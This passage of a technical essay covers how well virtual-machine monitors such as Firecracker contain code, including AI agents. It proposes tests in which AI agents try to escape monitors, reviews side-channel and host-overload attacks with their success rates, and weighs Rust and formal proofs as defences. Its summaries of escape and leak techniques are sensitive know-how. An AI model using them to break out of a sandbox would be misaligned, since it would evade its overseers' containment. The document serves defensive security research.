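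Like Dirty Frag, these flaws would help with an escape only after the attacker had taken over a monitor. Firecracker's system-call filter probably blocks access to many of them, but the attacker would need only one that it doesn't block. OpenAI's system also wrote a patch for each flaw, so a host with those patches should be safer than before the run.

August's failed attempt on Firecracker should therefore carry less weight with each new model. Marchand and colleagues found that success in their own tests tended to rise with the computing budget, and they similarly warn against treating a lack of successes at one budget as proof that no vulnerability exists. Anyone relying on the Firecracker result should repeat the test with the strongest agent available, on the configuration they use.

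### An experiment that varies only the language

A better experiment would give every monitor the same devices and privileges and change only the language. Several teams could build a small monitor with a virtio disk, a network card and a serial console from the same specification, half of them in C and half in Rust. Translating Firecracker into C would be simpler, but a faithful translation would copy its run-time checks and the structure that Rust required, so the C version would probably be unusually safe.

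Each monitor would run on the same fully patched kernel, under the same restricted account and system-call filter, and without nested virtualization. The C teams should also have fuzzers, hardened compilers and as much time for review as the Rust teams. Otherwise the experiment would only compare Rust with carelessly written C.

The agents would start inside the guest, with the monitor's source code and a fixed budget. The researchers would place one flag in the monitor's own memory and a different one on the host. An agent that submitted the monitor's flag would usually have broken through the monitor, but the researchers would have to check that it hadn't used a kernel bug to read the monitor's memory. With a single flag on the host, as in the Trail of Bits test, the result depends on both the monitor's weaknesses and the kernel's. Since both groups of monitors would share one kernel, its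 bugs could hide a real difference between the languages.

A test comparing C and Rust monitors would need many separately written monitors in each language. If hundreds of agents attacked just one of each, they would all face the same bugs, and the result might reflect one programmer's mistakes rather than the language. Suppose that the C monitors have one exploitable bug each on average and that Rust removes 70% of these bugs. Under the Poisson model, 63% of the C monitors and 26% of the Rust ones would have at least one exploitable bug. The researchers would need about 25 monitors in each language to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the 5% significance level, and more if the agents missed some of the bugs.

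Building fifty monitors would be expensive, but a single device such as the virtio disk might be enough, because it includes the shared memory and kernel buffers where Rust's guarantees are weakest. The researchers could also plant the same mistake in both languages, such as a missing length check, and record whether it led to an error, a crash or a takeover. This would require far fewer programs and would show how much Rust limits the harm from a given mistake, but not how often programmers make that mistake in each language.

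In the same experiment, the researchers could measure the effect of size by giving half of the monitors in each language a longer device list. If small C monitors resisted attack nearly as well as small Rust ones, Firecracker's record would be mostly due to its short device list. The researchers could also attack the same monitors again whenever a stronger AI model appeared, to find out whether Rust's advantage shrinks as attackers find more of the remaining bugs.

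## Laboratory attacks that work on correct code

Some attacks need no programming mistake in the monitor, so the language it is written in makes little difference to them. Researchers have read secrets through side effects of how processors work and have overloaded the host with ordinary guest requests.

### How a correct check can leak data

Waiting for data from memory is slow, so a modern processor predicts which way a program will go and runs ahead, which is called speculative execution. When a prediction is wrong, the processor discards the work, but traces of it remain, as MIT News explains. Suppose a monitor checks a guest's index against the length of a table before reading an entry. After many valid indexes, the processor predicts that the check will pass. If the next index is too large, the processor may read a byte past the end of the table before it finishes the check. The program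 never receives that byte, but if the next speculative step uses it to choose another address, the choice affects what is in the cache, the processor's small store of recently used data. An attacker who can measure memory access times may then be able to work out the byte. Attacks of this kind are known as Spectre, and researchers published the first ones in 2018.

Rust's run-time bounds check is of this kind. It stops the program from using the wrong byte, but the processor may already have read it. Programmers can add an instruction that halts speculation, or use arithmetic to force the index into range, but Rust doesn't require either measure, and both slow the program.

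### Firecracker in 2023

Weissman and colleagues tested whether Firecracker adds any protection of its own. They ran existing demonstration attacks on an Intel Skylake server running Linux 5.10, both directly on the host and in guests under Firecracker 1.0.0 and 1.4.0. For the Spectre tests between guests, they disabled address randomization to make the attacks easier to set up, so the results show that data can leak, but not how easily an attacker could steal a real customer's data.

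With AWS's recommended defences on, one kind of Spectre attack still leaked data from one guest to another. It worked even when the guests only took turns on a core, so disabling simultaneous multithreading (SMT), which lets one core run two threads at once, would not have stopped it.

Medusa is a different type of attack that picks up data left in small buffers inside the core. One Medusa variant leaked data between Firecracker guests but not between ordinary programs on the same machine, probably because of how virtualization handles memory addresses. Disabling SMT can reduce a processor's computing power by up to 30%, yet on its own it stopped only one of the Medusa leaks. A Linux setting that clears the buffers stopped the variant specific to Firecracker. AWS's advice did not mention this setting, although most Linux distributions turn it on by default.

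Weissman and colleagues thought the host kernel was probably safe from the Spectre attacks, because Linux has extra defences where it enters and leaves a guest. AWS told them that further measures protected its own services. It agreed that Firecracker depends on processor updates and secure operating systems for this kind of protection, and planned to revise its advice.

The individual leaks are out of date, since they were found on one older processor running software from 2023. Newer versions of Firecracker probably still rely on the layers around it, because that reliance is part of its design.

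### VMScape and the monitor's own memory

The defences in Linux stopped guests from influencing predictions in the host kernel but did not fully protect the monitor. In 2025 researchers at ETH Zurich exploited this gap with an attack called VMScape. A guest trains the processor's branch predictor, the part that guesses where a program will go next, to guess wrongly while the processor runs the monitor.

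The researchers attacked unmodified QEMU on an AMD Zen 4 processor, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *New Spectre Branch Target Injection, Spectre-BTI, Attack Primitives On CPUs (ETH Zurich)*. SC Media reports that they read QEMU's memory at 32 bytes per second with 98.7% accuracy, and that the attack succeeded 43% of the time. It could expose a disk encryption key in 128 seconds. SC Media puts the whole attack at under 13 minutes, while SecurityWeek's *VMScape* gives 1,092 seconds, or about 18 minutes. Copying a gigabyte at 32 bytes per second would take about a year, so an attacker has to know which part of memory to read.

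Without the fix, a guest could in principle influence predictions in Firecracker and Cloud Hypervisor too. The attacker would need a suitable sequence of instructions in the monitor's compiled code, and a small monitor probably contains fewer such sequences. A Firecracker process also serves only one guest and may hold few secrets besides that guest's data. But the Linux kernel documentation's *VMSCAPE* warns that an ordinary program in the guest may be able to attack that guest's kernel through the monitor.

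Linux's fix clears the branch predictor after a guest exits and before the monitor resumes. Red Hat's *CVE-2025-40300* says the overhead is highest for workloads that switch to the monitor often, and Intel's *More Information on VMSCAPE* lists lower-overhead alternatives for some of its processors. Operators could avoid many of these switches by using vhost to handle virtio queues in the host kernel, but the Vghost flaw was in that code.

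### A key stolen from a neighbouring guest

Hertogh, Quakkelaar and colleagues, in *Rain*, attacked production machines at Google and Amazon from virtual machines they rented like any other customer. Both companies gave permission, and the researchers used reserved hosts so only their own guests were at risk.

The attack targeted older Intel processors with L1TF, a flaw discovered in 2018 that lets a guest speculatively read any host memory in its core's cache, regardless of the page tables meant to confine the guest. Cloud providers had responded by clearing the cache before a guest runs and by not running mutually untrusted guests on the same core at the same time.

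Hertogh and colleagues got around this by making KVM load the data they wanted. KVM contained an array lookup with a correct bounds check. When the processor mispredicted the check, it loaded memory of the attacker's choice into the cache, where the guest could read it. The attack required the attacker's two virtual processors to be on the same core, and the rule about sharing cores helped by putting them there. Google had tried to remove such lookups from KVM in 2020 but missed this one.

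On Google's cloud, the attack recovered a web server's complete private key from another guest in 25 of 28 runs, taking 14.2 hours on average. It read about one byte per second, and about half of its readings were wrong. The researchers could still check the result, because the key is made from two large prime numbers and a misread number is almost never prime. Heavy activity by other guests made no significant difference, and neither company's monitoring detected the attack.

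Most of the time went on finding the array in memory, which could take from half an hour to three days. An eight-hour limit, like the one Amazon sets for AI agent sessions, would have interrupted many runs, but a lucky attacker could have finished in about four hours.

On Amazon's cloud, the attack read only non-sensitive host data, because Amazon's hypervisor keeps guests' memory out of the host kernel's address space. Google has since deployed a related defence, and Linux has fixed the lookup.

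Hertogh and colleagues point out that even host data that is not secret can help an attacker defeat address randomization or work out what to overwrite when exploiting a memory error.

### Processors and settings still exposed

Many Spectre defences clear the branch predictor and rely on it staying clean until the kernel uses it. *TONTOU* (Trujillo and Yan, 2026) showed that a well-timed interrupt can corrupt it before then. On an AMD Zen 2 processor with the default defences on, an ordinary program read kernel memory at 5.47 bytes per second and found the password-hash file in five of ten attempts. In a virtual machine, this attack would threaten the guest's own kernel. Trujillo and Yan did not claim to have attacked a host from a guest.

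Linux has a fix for AMD processors, according to The Hacker News' *Side-Channel Attack*. Trujillo and Yan also caused mispredictions in the kernel on Intel processors, but Intel's *TONTOU* (2026) says the company has seen no complete attack on its processors and plans no further guidance.

| Attack | Processors | What leaves a host exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Medusa | Intel Skylake (tested in 2023) | Buffer clearing is off or, for some variants, SMT is on |
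| Spectre between Firecracker guests | Intel Skylake (tested in 2023) | Guests of different customers use the same core |
| VMScape | AMD Zen series; Intel Skylake, Cascade Lake, and Alder Lake or newer, with some exceptions | The kernel lacks the 2025 fix |
| L1TF combined with a KVM lookup | Intel up to Coffee Lake | SMT is on, guest memory is in the host kernel's address space, and KVM has a usable lookup |
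| Interrupt injection (*TONTOU*) | AMD Zen 2 | The kernel lacks the 2026 fix |

Other disclosures are less clear about what an attacker could gain. AWS's *CVE-2025-35979* (2026) describes a leak through shared predictor state on some Intel processors while a guest is running, but does not specify whose data is exposed. *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with support for Live Migration* (2026) reports that a guest could cause speculative out-of-bounds reads in the privileged Intel software behind TDX, a feature that protects guests from their own host.

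An operator can prevent many leaks between customers by giving each one a separate server. *AI Code Sandboxes* leaves these attacks out of its comparison because it assumes that one operator owns everything on the machine. That assumption is reasonable for a company running its own agents, although agents working for different people may still hold secrets that the other agents should not see.

A virtual machine is still a better starting point for isolation than a shared process. Cloudflare Workers runs code from different customers without giving each a virtual machine. In August 2026, according to The Hacker News, researchers leaked an access token between two programs on the service at up to 12 bits per second. The researchers owned both programs, and Cloudflare has since strengthened its defences.

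### Ordinary requests that overload the host

A guest can also cause harm with requests that the monitor and the kernel handle as their developers intended. In *Attacks are Forwarded*, Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2023) tested eight attacks that exploit how guest operations create work for the host. They targeted containers in Firecracker microVMs and in Kata Containers with QEMU, on their own machines and on servers at AWS and Alibaba Cloud.

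The disk attack is the simplest. When Firecracker passes on a guest's disk writes, the host kernel keeps the data in memory until it can save it to disk. Linux limits the total unsaved data on the host, and once guests reach that limit, the kernel makes every program wait for the disk. On the researchers' own machine, one attacking container slowed a neighbour's disk writes by 86.7%. On an AWS server with 192 GB of memory, two attackers slowed them by 70% and ten by 92.9%.

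In another attack, guests consumed 68% of the host's processor time by making KVM's timer in the host kernel tick very fast. Linux did not count this work towards the guests' resource limits. With 20 attackers, a neighbour's score on a processor benchmark fell by 86.6%. Firecracker was more vulnerable to this attack than QEMU, a larger monitor written in C, which used a different timer and resisted it. Xiao and colleagues also filled the host's table of network connections, which made a neighbour lose up to 60% of its packets.

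Two of the eight attacks gained privileges on the host, both through helper programs. Kata's file-sharing helper could create a file that gave an ordinary host user the rights of the administrator's group. The tool that starts containers in Firecracker failed to check a path supplied by the user, so the user could gain access to the administrator's directory, or empty a system file and crash the host. Both attacks exploited logic bugs in the helpers, so they are not attacks on correct code. The Firecracker tool was written in Go, which is also memory-safe.

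By the time the paper came out, developers had fixed both helpers and Firecracker's connection-table problem. For the other five attacks, including those on the disk and the timer, they instead suggested that operators limit the rate of a guest's requests, count the kernel's work against the guest's allowance or disable the timer. Operators who have not taken these precautions may still be exposed.

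Resource limits remain a weak point. *Enjoy the Free Lunch, Someone Paid for Us*, published in 2026, describes how containers in microVMs on AWS, Azure and Alibaba Cloud could use memory and storage that the providers did not count or bill. The attack redirects a program's memory requests to files that the accounting does not cover.

VMScape counts as an escape because it reads host memory, but the overload attacks do not. No attack in these studies took full control of a host through a correct monitor and kernel.

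### Whether a proof would do better

Most proofs of correctness treat memory as a set of locations that hold values, and leave out caches, predictors and time. They also assume that the processor follows its documented rules. Even if a hypervisor were proved never to give a guest a page-table entry that leads to another guest's memory, L1TF would still work, because the processor ignores the table during speculative execution. A verified system on such a processor would need the same firmware updates, cache clearing and rules about sharing cores as a Rust monitor on KVM. Verification therefore improves on a Rust monitor much less against hardware leaks than against ordinary bugs.

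Some work on verified systems addresses timing. Researchers working on seL4 have developed time protection, in which the kernel divides shared caches among programs, clears the processor's other shared state when it switches between them, and makes each switch take a fixed time. They have also worked on proving, with a simplified model of the hardware, that these measures close timing channels. Proofs have an advantage here because Rust's type system cannot express such a property.

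But this kind of proof covers only the hardware state in its model, and it assumes that the processor's clearing instructions work. Weissman and colleagues note that after Intel's first update for clearing buffers, some Skylake processors filled them with old and possibly secret data. *TONTOU* showed that a predictor might not stay clean after the kernel cleared it. A proof that assumed it would stay clean would have remained mathematically valid but would not have stopped the attack.

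Proofs could help more against attacks that overload the host. A specification could limit each guest to its share of processor time and of data waiting to be written to disk, and proving that the system meets it would rule out the disk and timer attacks. But the proof would have to cover the host kernel's disk, timer and scheduling code, most of which is outside the monitor.

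## What memory safety costs and what proofs would add

Proofs that cover so much code take a lot of work, whereas Rust seems to add little work when developers are writing new code anyway. The best evidence comes from Google's Android team, where Vander Stoep compares Rust and C++ changes of similar size by Google's own developers, many of whom use both languages. The Rust changes need about 20% fewer revisions and spend about 25% less time in review. Developers also roll back medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often as C++ ones. Rollbacks are especially disruptive because they can delay other teams and lead to an investigation and another round of review.

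Rust does better than C++ on these measures, even before counting any security benefit. But the figures exclude the time developers spend before submitting a change, and Rust's compiler makes them fix some bugs during that time. Teams may also have chosen Rust for jobs that suit it. Rust's advantage in review time grew significantly between 2023 and 2024, which Vander Stoep suspects was due to growing expertise. A team new to Rust can therefore expect a smaller advantage at first, and it has to pay for training. Google is adding a unit on unsafe code to its Rust course, and monitor developers need that training more than most.

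The comparison covers only new and actively developed code, so it does not measure the cost of replacing a working C program or the features lost in the switch. An operator who moves from QEMU to Firecracker gives up most of QEMU's devices, and must either change the guests or pay someone to write the devices the guests still need.

### Rewriting code that already works

Published accounts of rewriting isolation software describe the difficulties in more detail than the cost. Edera's *Rust or Bust* describes the company's rewrite of Xen's control plane, the software that manages virtual machines. The rewrite left the hypervisor itself in C. Edera had to pay for tooling and training, design the interfaces between Rust and the existing Xen components, and fix slow communication between the two languages. Edera, which sells the resulting software, considers the investment worthwhile but gives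 no figures.

In *On Implementing a Secure Rust-based Linux KVM Hypervisor*, Chang (2023) describes rewriting the core of SeKVM in Rust. SeKVM is a version of KVM in which a small core, written mostly in C, protects guests from the rest of the host kernel. Chang first had to move SeKVM from Linux 4.18 to 5.15, because the kernel functions it called had changed. He also had to extend the kernel's build system, because Linux 5.15 did not support Rust. The Rust and C code had to use exactly the same layout for shared data, or each would read different bytes for the same field.

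Chang translated one function at a time so that he could test each one before moving on. This produced C-like Rust with many unsafe blocks. In a second pass, he removed the unnecessary ones and made better use of Rust's types. A team that stopped after the first pass would have done most of the rewriting but kept much of the risk. The finished core still needs unsafe code for assembly instructions, calls to C and raw memory access. It runs ordinary applications with modest overhead compared with KVM and SeKVM.

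Chang does not report how many hours the work took. It fit within a master's thesis, with contributions from two other students, but the C core had only about 3,800 lines, less than a twentieth of Firecracker's size.

### The scale of a full proof

seL4 had 8,700 lines of C when its developers first completed its proof in 2009. According to Trustworthy Systems' *Proof Statistics*, designing, building and proving the kernel took about 25 person-years, including a lot of new research, and its developers thought they could repeat the work in under 10. At the faster rate, a program of Firecracker's size could take nearly 100 person-years, if the effort grew only in proportion to the code.

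Developers can buy part of that assurance for much less, either by checking weaker properties or by proving a smaller piece of code.

### Checking Firecracker with Kani

Kani is an open-source model checker developed at AWS. It turns Rust code and a property into a logical formula, and a solver then searches for inputs that break the property. If none exist, the property holds for every input that the check covers. The developer writes a harness, which looks like an ordinary test but uses arbitrary values instead of particular ones. Loops need a bound because Kani copies the loop body a fixed number of times.

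The tool's developers, writing as Kani (2022), applied it to the code that parses disk requests in Firecracker. Firecracker expects a read request to be a chain of three descriptors. The first points to a buffer containing the request type and sector number, which the device may only read. The second points to space for the data and the third to space for a status byte, and the device may write to both. The virtio standard requires all the readable buffers to come before the writable ones, but a hostile guest can ignore that. The property to check was therefore:

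if the parser accepts a request, no readable buffer comes after a writable one.

The harness replaced guest memory with a stand-in that returned an arbitrary value at every read. The proof was bounded at three descriptors of 16 bytes each. With the 16-byte request header, that makes 512 bits of guest-controlled input, or 2^512 possible cases. Kani confirmed the property for all of them in a few seconds. When the developers deliberately removed the check that the third buffer was writable, Kani reported the error.

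This harness covers a guest that changes its memory between two reads, because each read returns a fresh value. But the stand-in replaced the guest-memory library, so the check did not cover that library's unsafe code.

Three descriptors were enough because the parser reads no more than that. Larger bounds can make a check impractical. Firecracker's rate limiter, which restricts a guest's disk and network traffic, finds the greatest common divisor of two numbers with a loop that can run up to 93 times. Delmas, Hassan and colleagues (2026), in *Kani*, set a bound of 94, and the check did not finish within an hour. They then wrote a loop invariant, a statement that stays true on every pass, which let Kani check the loop in 0.54 seconds without a bound. However, the solver could not prove that the result divides both numbers. The contract they proved guarantees only that the result is greater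 than zero, so a function that always returned 1 would also satisfy it.

Even so, Kani has found bugs in the rate limiter. The limiter gives a guest tokens as time passes, each worth one byte of traffic. Suppose a guest earns two tokens every 3 nanoseconds. After 11 nanoseconds it has earned seven whole tokens, which should account for 10.5 nanoseconds, but the code rounded this down to 10. The limiter could therefore credit the guest twice for the same half-nanosecond. By timing its requests carefully, the guest could exceed its limit by up to 0.01% in some cases. Firecracker's developers had written a proof by hand that the limiter's clock would stay accurate, but that proof also contained a rounding mistake.

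According to the project's later post, Kani (2023), two engineers worked together for seven months and wrote 27 harnesses. They found five bugs in the rate limiter and one in the virtio code that let a guest crash its monitor at start-up. By 2026 Firecracker had 34 harnesses, and Delmas and colleagues report that running them on each code change takes 21 minutes.

The harnesses can miss serious flaws in the same code. One checks when Firecracker notifies a guest about finished requests, but it starts with a fixed-size queue and assumes that the queue's memory layout is valid. AWS attributes CVE-2026-5747 to changes in queue settings after device activation. The guest could break that kind of assumption, so the harness would have passed with the flaw present.

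Kani also doesn't check how threads interact, and it doesn't check what C code does unless the developer supplies a stand-in for that code. It could have found Cloud Hypervisor's use-after-free only with a stand-in for the host kernel that finished disk requests out of order.

### Proofs written beside Rust code

Verus, another tool for Rust, can prove more complicated properties. *KVerus* (2026) explains that developers write the specification and parts of the proof in the same file as the code. Verus then passes the resulting conditions to a solver. If the solver fails, developers add intermediate steps or prove smaller facts first. The specification for a guest-memory library might require it to grant access only if the whole range lies inside guest memory. The proof would then fail if the addition in the range check could wrap round.

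Delmas and colleagues cite published Verus case studies with about 31,000 lines of proof for 6,100 lines of code. The proofs also need maintenance, and a new version of Verus can break one that used to pass.

### A small proved core under KVM

*A Secure and Formally Verified Linux KVM Hypervisor* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2021) describes SeKVM, which was designed to protect guests without verifying all of KVM. SeKVM moves control over guests' memory and processor state into a core of 3,800 lines. The rest of KVM and the entire host kernel run with fewer privileges on an ARM processor and cannot reach a guest's private memory without going through the core. Li and colleagues proved that the core protects the confidentiality and integrity of each guest's data even if an attacker controls everything else.

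The verification used Coq, a proof assistant (a program that checks every step of a proof), and took two person-years. At that rate, verifying the more than two million lines of KVM and Linux would take over a thousand person-years.

The proof that the code met its specification had missed most of the bugs Li and colleagues found, because the specification itself was insecure. They illustrate the danger with a function that should give a guest one page of memory. A faulty version first gives the guest the next page, which belongs to a neighbour, and then replaces it with the right one. The final result is correct, so a proof that covers only the result would miss the error. But the guest may be running on another processor core and could read its neighbour's data before the page is replaced.

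A core like this would limit the damage from many flaws in the host kernel. An attacker who took over Linux through its networking code would still control the host's devices and could shut down every guest, but could not read the guests' private memory. Guests would have to encrypt their disk and network traffic, since the untrusted kernel handles both. The proof does not cover side channels.

Chang objects that such a proof goes out of date whenever the code changes, and the proof does not cover his Rust version of the core. In follow-up work, Li, Li and colleagues verified several versions of KVM and organised the proof in layers so they could reuse parts of it, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

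### The Nitro Isolation Engine

Amazon combined Rust and proof in the Nitro Isolation Engine, which separates virtual machines on its EC2 cloud service. Saidi's *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine* states that the engine is written in Rust and is available on all instances that use Amazon's Graviton5 processor. Amazon Science's *EC2’s formally verified “isolation engine” provides mathematical assurance of virtual-machine isolation* adds that customers get it by default and it is always on.

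The design resembles SeKVM's. Amazon's existing Nitro Hypervisor still controls which virtual machines are created and when they run, but it no longer has direct access to their data. Any operation that touches a guest's state must go through the engine, which checks each request.

Amazon's engineers wrote the engine to be formally verified, using a restricted form of Rust that leaves out features that are hard to reason about, such as traits. The proof covers memory safety, freedom from run-time errors, behaviour that matches the specification, and the confidentiality and integrity of guests' data. Even simple cases in the specification can need a long formal statement, such as when a virtual processor asks to switch itself on. The processor must already be on to make the request, so the engine has to return a particular error and leave everything else unchanged.

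In *Nitro Isolation Engine*, Mulligan (2025) put the models and proofs at around 260,000 lines in December 2025. He also reports that the team used Kani for lighter checks and Verus, among other tools, for the locks that coordinate processor cores. Becker, Chong and colleagues (2026) report that the total has since grown to about 330,000 lines and that the work so far covers the core calls for managing virtual machines, guest power management, some utility calls and part of the code that handles memory faults and other exceptions. The team has yet to prove the code for managing PCI devices and the virtual interrupt controller.

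The proof covers only part of Nitro's engine and not the larger hypervisor above it, so Saidi's description of Nitro as the first formally verified cloud hypervisor is generous. Like other proofs, this one assumes that the compiler and hardware work correctly. Still, the engine is the strongest evidence that a company can formally verify isolation code and run it in a commercial cloud.

It does not protect Firecracker guests on one Linux server from each other, because they still depend on that server's kernel.

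Reid's *A secure and formally verified Linux KVM hypervisor* gives the size of SeKVM's specifications and proofs, which allows a rough comparison. The Kani row uses Hifitime, a time-keeping library that Delmas and colleagues checked in detail. A dash means the accounts above give no figure.

| Work | Lines of code | Lines of specification, proof or harness | Lines of these per line of code | Labour |
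|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kani on Hifitime | 9,500 | 1,674 | 0.2 | – |
| Verus case studies | 6,100 | 31,000 | 5 | – |
| SeKVM's core | 3,800 | 32,700 | 9 | 2 person-years |
| Nitro Isolation Engine | – | 330,000 | – | – |

Kani is much cheaper per line partly because it checks simpler properties. A buyer who wants proof that guests cannot read each other's data would have to pay for a proof effort closer to those in the last two rows.

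### Whether anyone wrote down the right property

CVE-2026-27211 let a Cloud Hypervisor guest pass off its raw disk as a QCOW image and read host files. The flaw involved no memory error, so a proof of memory safety would have succeeded without revealing it.

A specification of the format detector might not have helped either. The obvious specification requires the detector to report QCOW if and only if the file starts with QCOW's identifying bytes. The faulty monitor probably met that requirement, so proving that it did would have given its developers false confidence.

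A better property is that the monitor opens only files the operator has approved. This would have caught the flaw if the specification's author had thought carefully about QCOW's references to other files. Those references are a legitimate feature, so the specification must allow some of them, but allowing any file named in the image would have repeated the mistake in the code.

Confidentiality can also be stated without mentioning disk formats. If two hosts differ only in the contents of a password file that the guest has no right to read, the same guest must see the same results on both. With the flaw, the guest could name the password file, restart and read different bytes on each host, so the proof would fail. SeKVM and the Nitro Isolation Engine have confidentiality properties of this kind, but those properties protect guests' data and would not cover files that a monitor opens on the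 host. Someone would have to prove the property for Cloud Hypervisor itself.

Other flaws would have violated properties that are short enough to state in one line. It would be harder to model the surroundings accurately.

| Flaw | Property that would rule it out | What the proof must take into account |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-5747, Firecracker's PCI code | A guest cannot change the settings of an active queue | Every order in which a guest can write to the device's registers |
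| CVE-2026-45782, Cloud Hypervisor's disk code | The monitor frees a buffer only after the kernel has finished with it | A kernel that may finish requests in any order |
| CVE-2026-1386, Firecracker's jailer | The jailer writes only inside the monitor's directory | Links, and other users who can change the directory |
| PwnEscape | The kernel never reads or writes outside a packet's buffer | Linux's networking code |

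The first property follows from the rules for virtio devices, so a developer could have written it down before anyone found the flaw. It would probably have been the easiest to check. Checking the last would have required a proof about a large body of old C code that its developers never designed for verification.

### How AI changes the price of a proof

Most of the skilled labour in verification used to go into writing out the steps of proofs, and AI can now do much of that work. In *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification*, Kan and Kan (2026) gave a general coding agent, running Claude Opus 4.7, statements to prove from verified-software projects in Coq. The agent chose its own approach and proved every statement without an expert's help, including all 318 from the reglang library. Earlier AI provers had proved only about one in eight of those. The library is public,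 so the model may have seen some of its human-written proofs in training.

Proofs are unusually well suited to AI because the proof assistant rejects any invalid step, so nobody has to trust the AI's reasoning. The AI can keep trying until the proof assistant accepts its proof, and a person needs to review only the statement being proved and its assumptions.

*Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler* (2026) describes a larger task, in which researchers used Claude Code to prove that one stage of a compiler works correctly. They reviewed the results and gave high-level guidance, but rarely had to explain the reasoning.

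The work closest to isolation software uses the seL4 kernel. *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (2026) presents a system that writes complete proofs of theorems about the kernel for Isabelle, the proof assistant that Amazon also used. General models have performed poorly with seL4's specialised proof commands. In an example from *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026), two general models correctly identified the kind of proof required but misused one of the main seL4 commands. The researchers instead trained a model to propose each step and used fixed rules to repair its mistakes.

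These seL4 projects start with theorems that people have already stated. None of the AI projects wrote a specification and proof for a new hypervisor or monitor, so their results don't show how much work that would take. They do suggest that maintaining proofs will take less work. Somebody has to repair a kernel's proofs when the kernel changes, and an agent that can do this would weaken Chang's main objection to verification.

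AI can draft specifications too, but a proof assistant cannot check whether a specification describes what people want. Delmas and colleagues used an AI assistant to write contracts for Hifitime, with a researcher choosing the functions and reviewing the results. The work exposed six bugs, including a wrong sign that an existing test had marked as correct. They argue that the AI's contracts need no trust because Kani checks each one against the code, and they point to three drafts that failed. Two of those made the solver run out of time and the third did not compile. None was a contract that passed but specified too little, which is the more dangerous mistake. They acknowledge elsewhere in the paper that Kani may accept a wrong or empty contract.

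### AI and the price of a port

AI should also make it easier to translate C into Rust. Chang's first pass, in which he translated and tested one function at a time, is work that coding agents do well. His second pass would be harder to automate. A translation full of raw pointers can behave exactly like the C original and pass the same tests, but it adds little safety. A person or an agent has to decide which part of the program owns each piece of memory and then show that the remaining unsafe code is sound.

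None of the AI projects above ported a hypervisor, and Chang's and Edera's accounts give no labour figures to compare with an AI's costs. SeKVM would be a good test case for measuring the cost of both translation and proof. Its core already has a specification and a proved C version, and Chang has written a Rust version for a newer kernel. Researchers could ask an agent to produce its own Rust translation, count the unsafe code that remains, and then have the agent prove the translation against an updated specification. The cost of that experiment would be more useful to know than any estimate based on compilers or mathematics.
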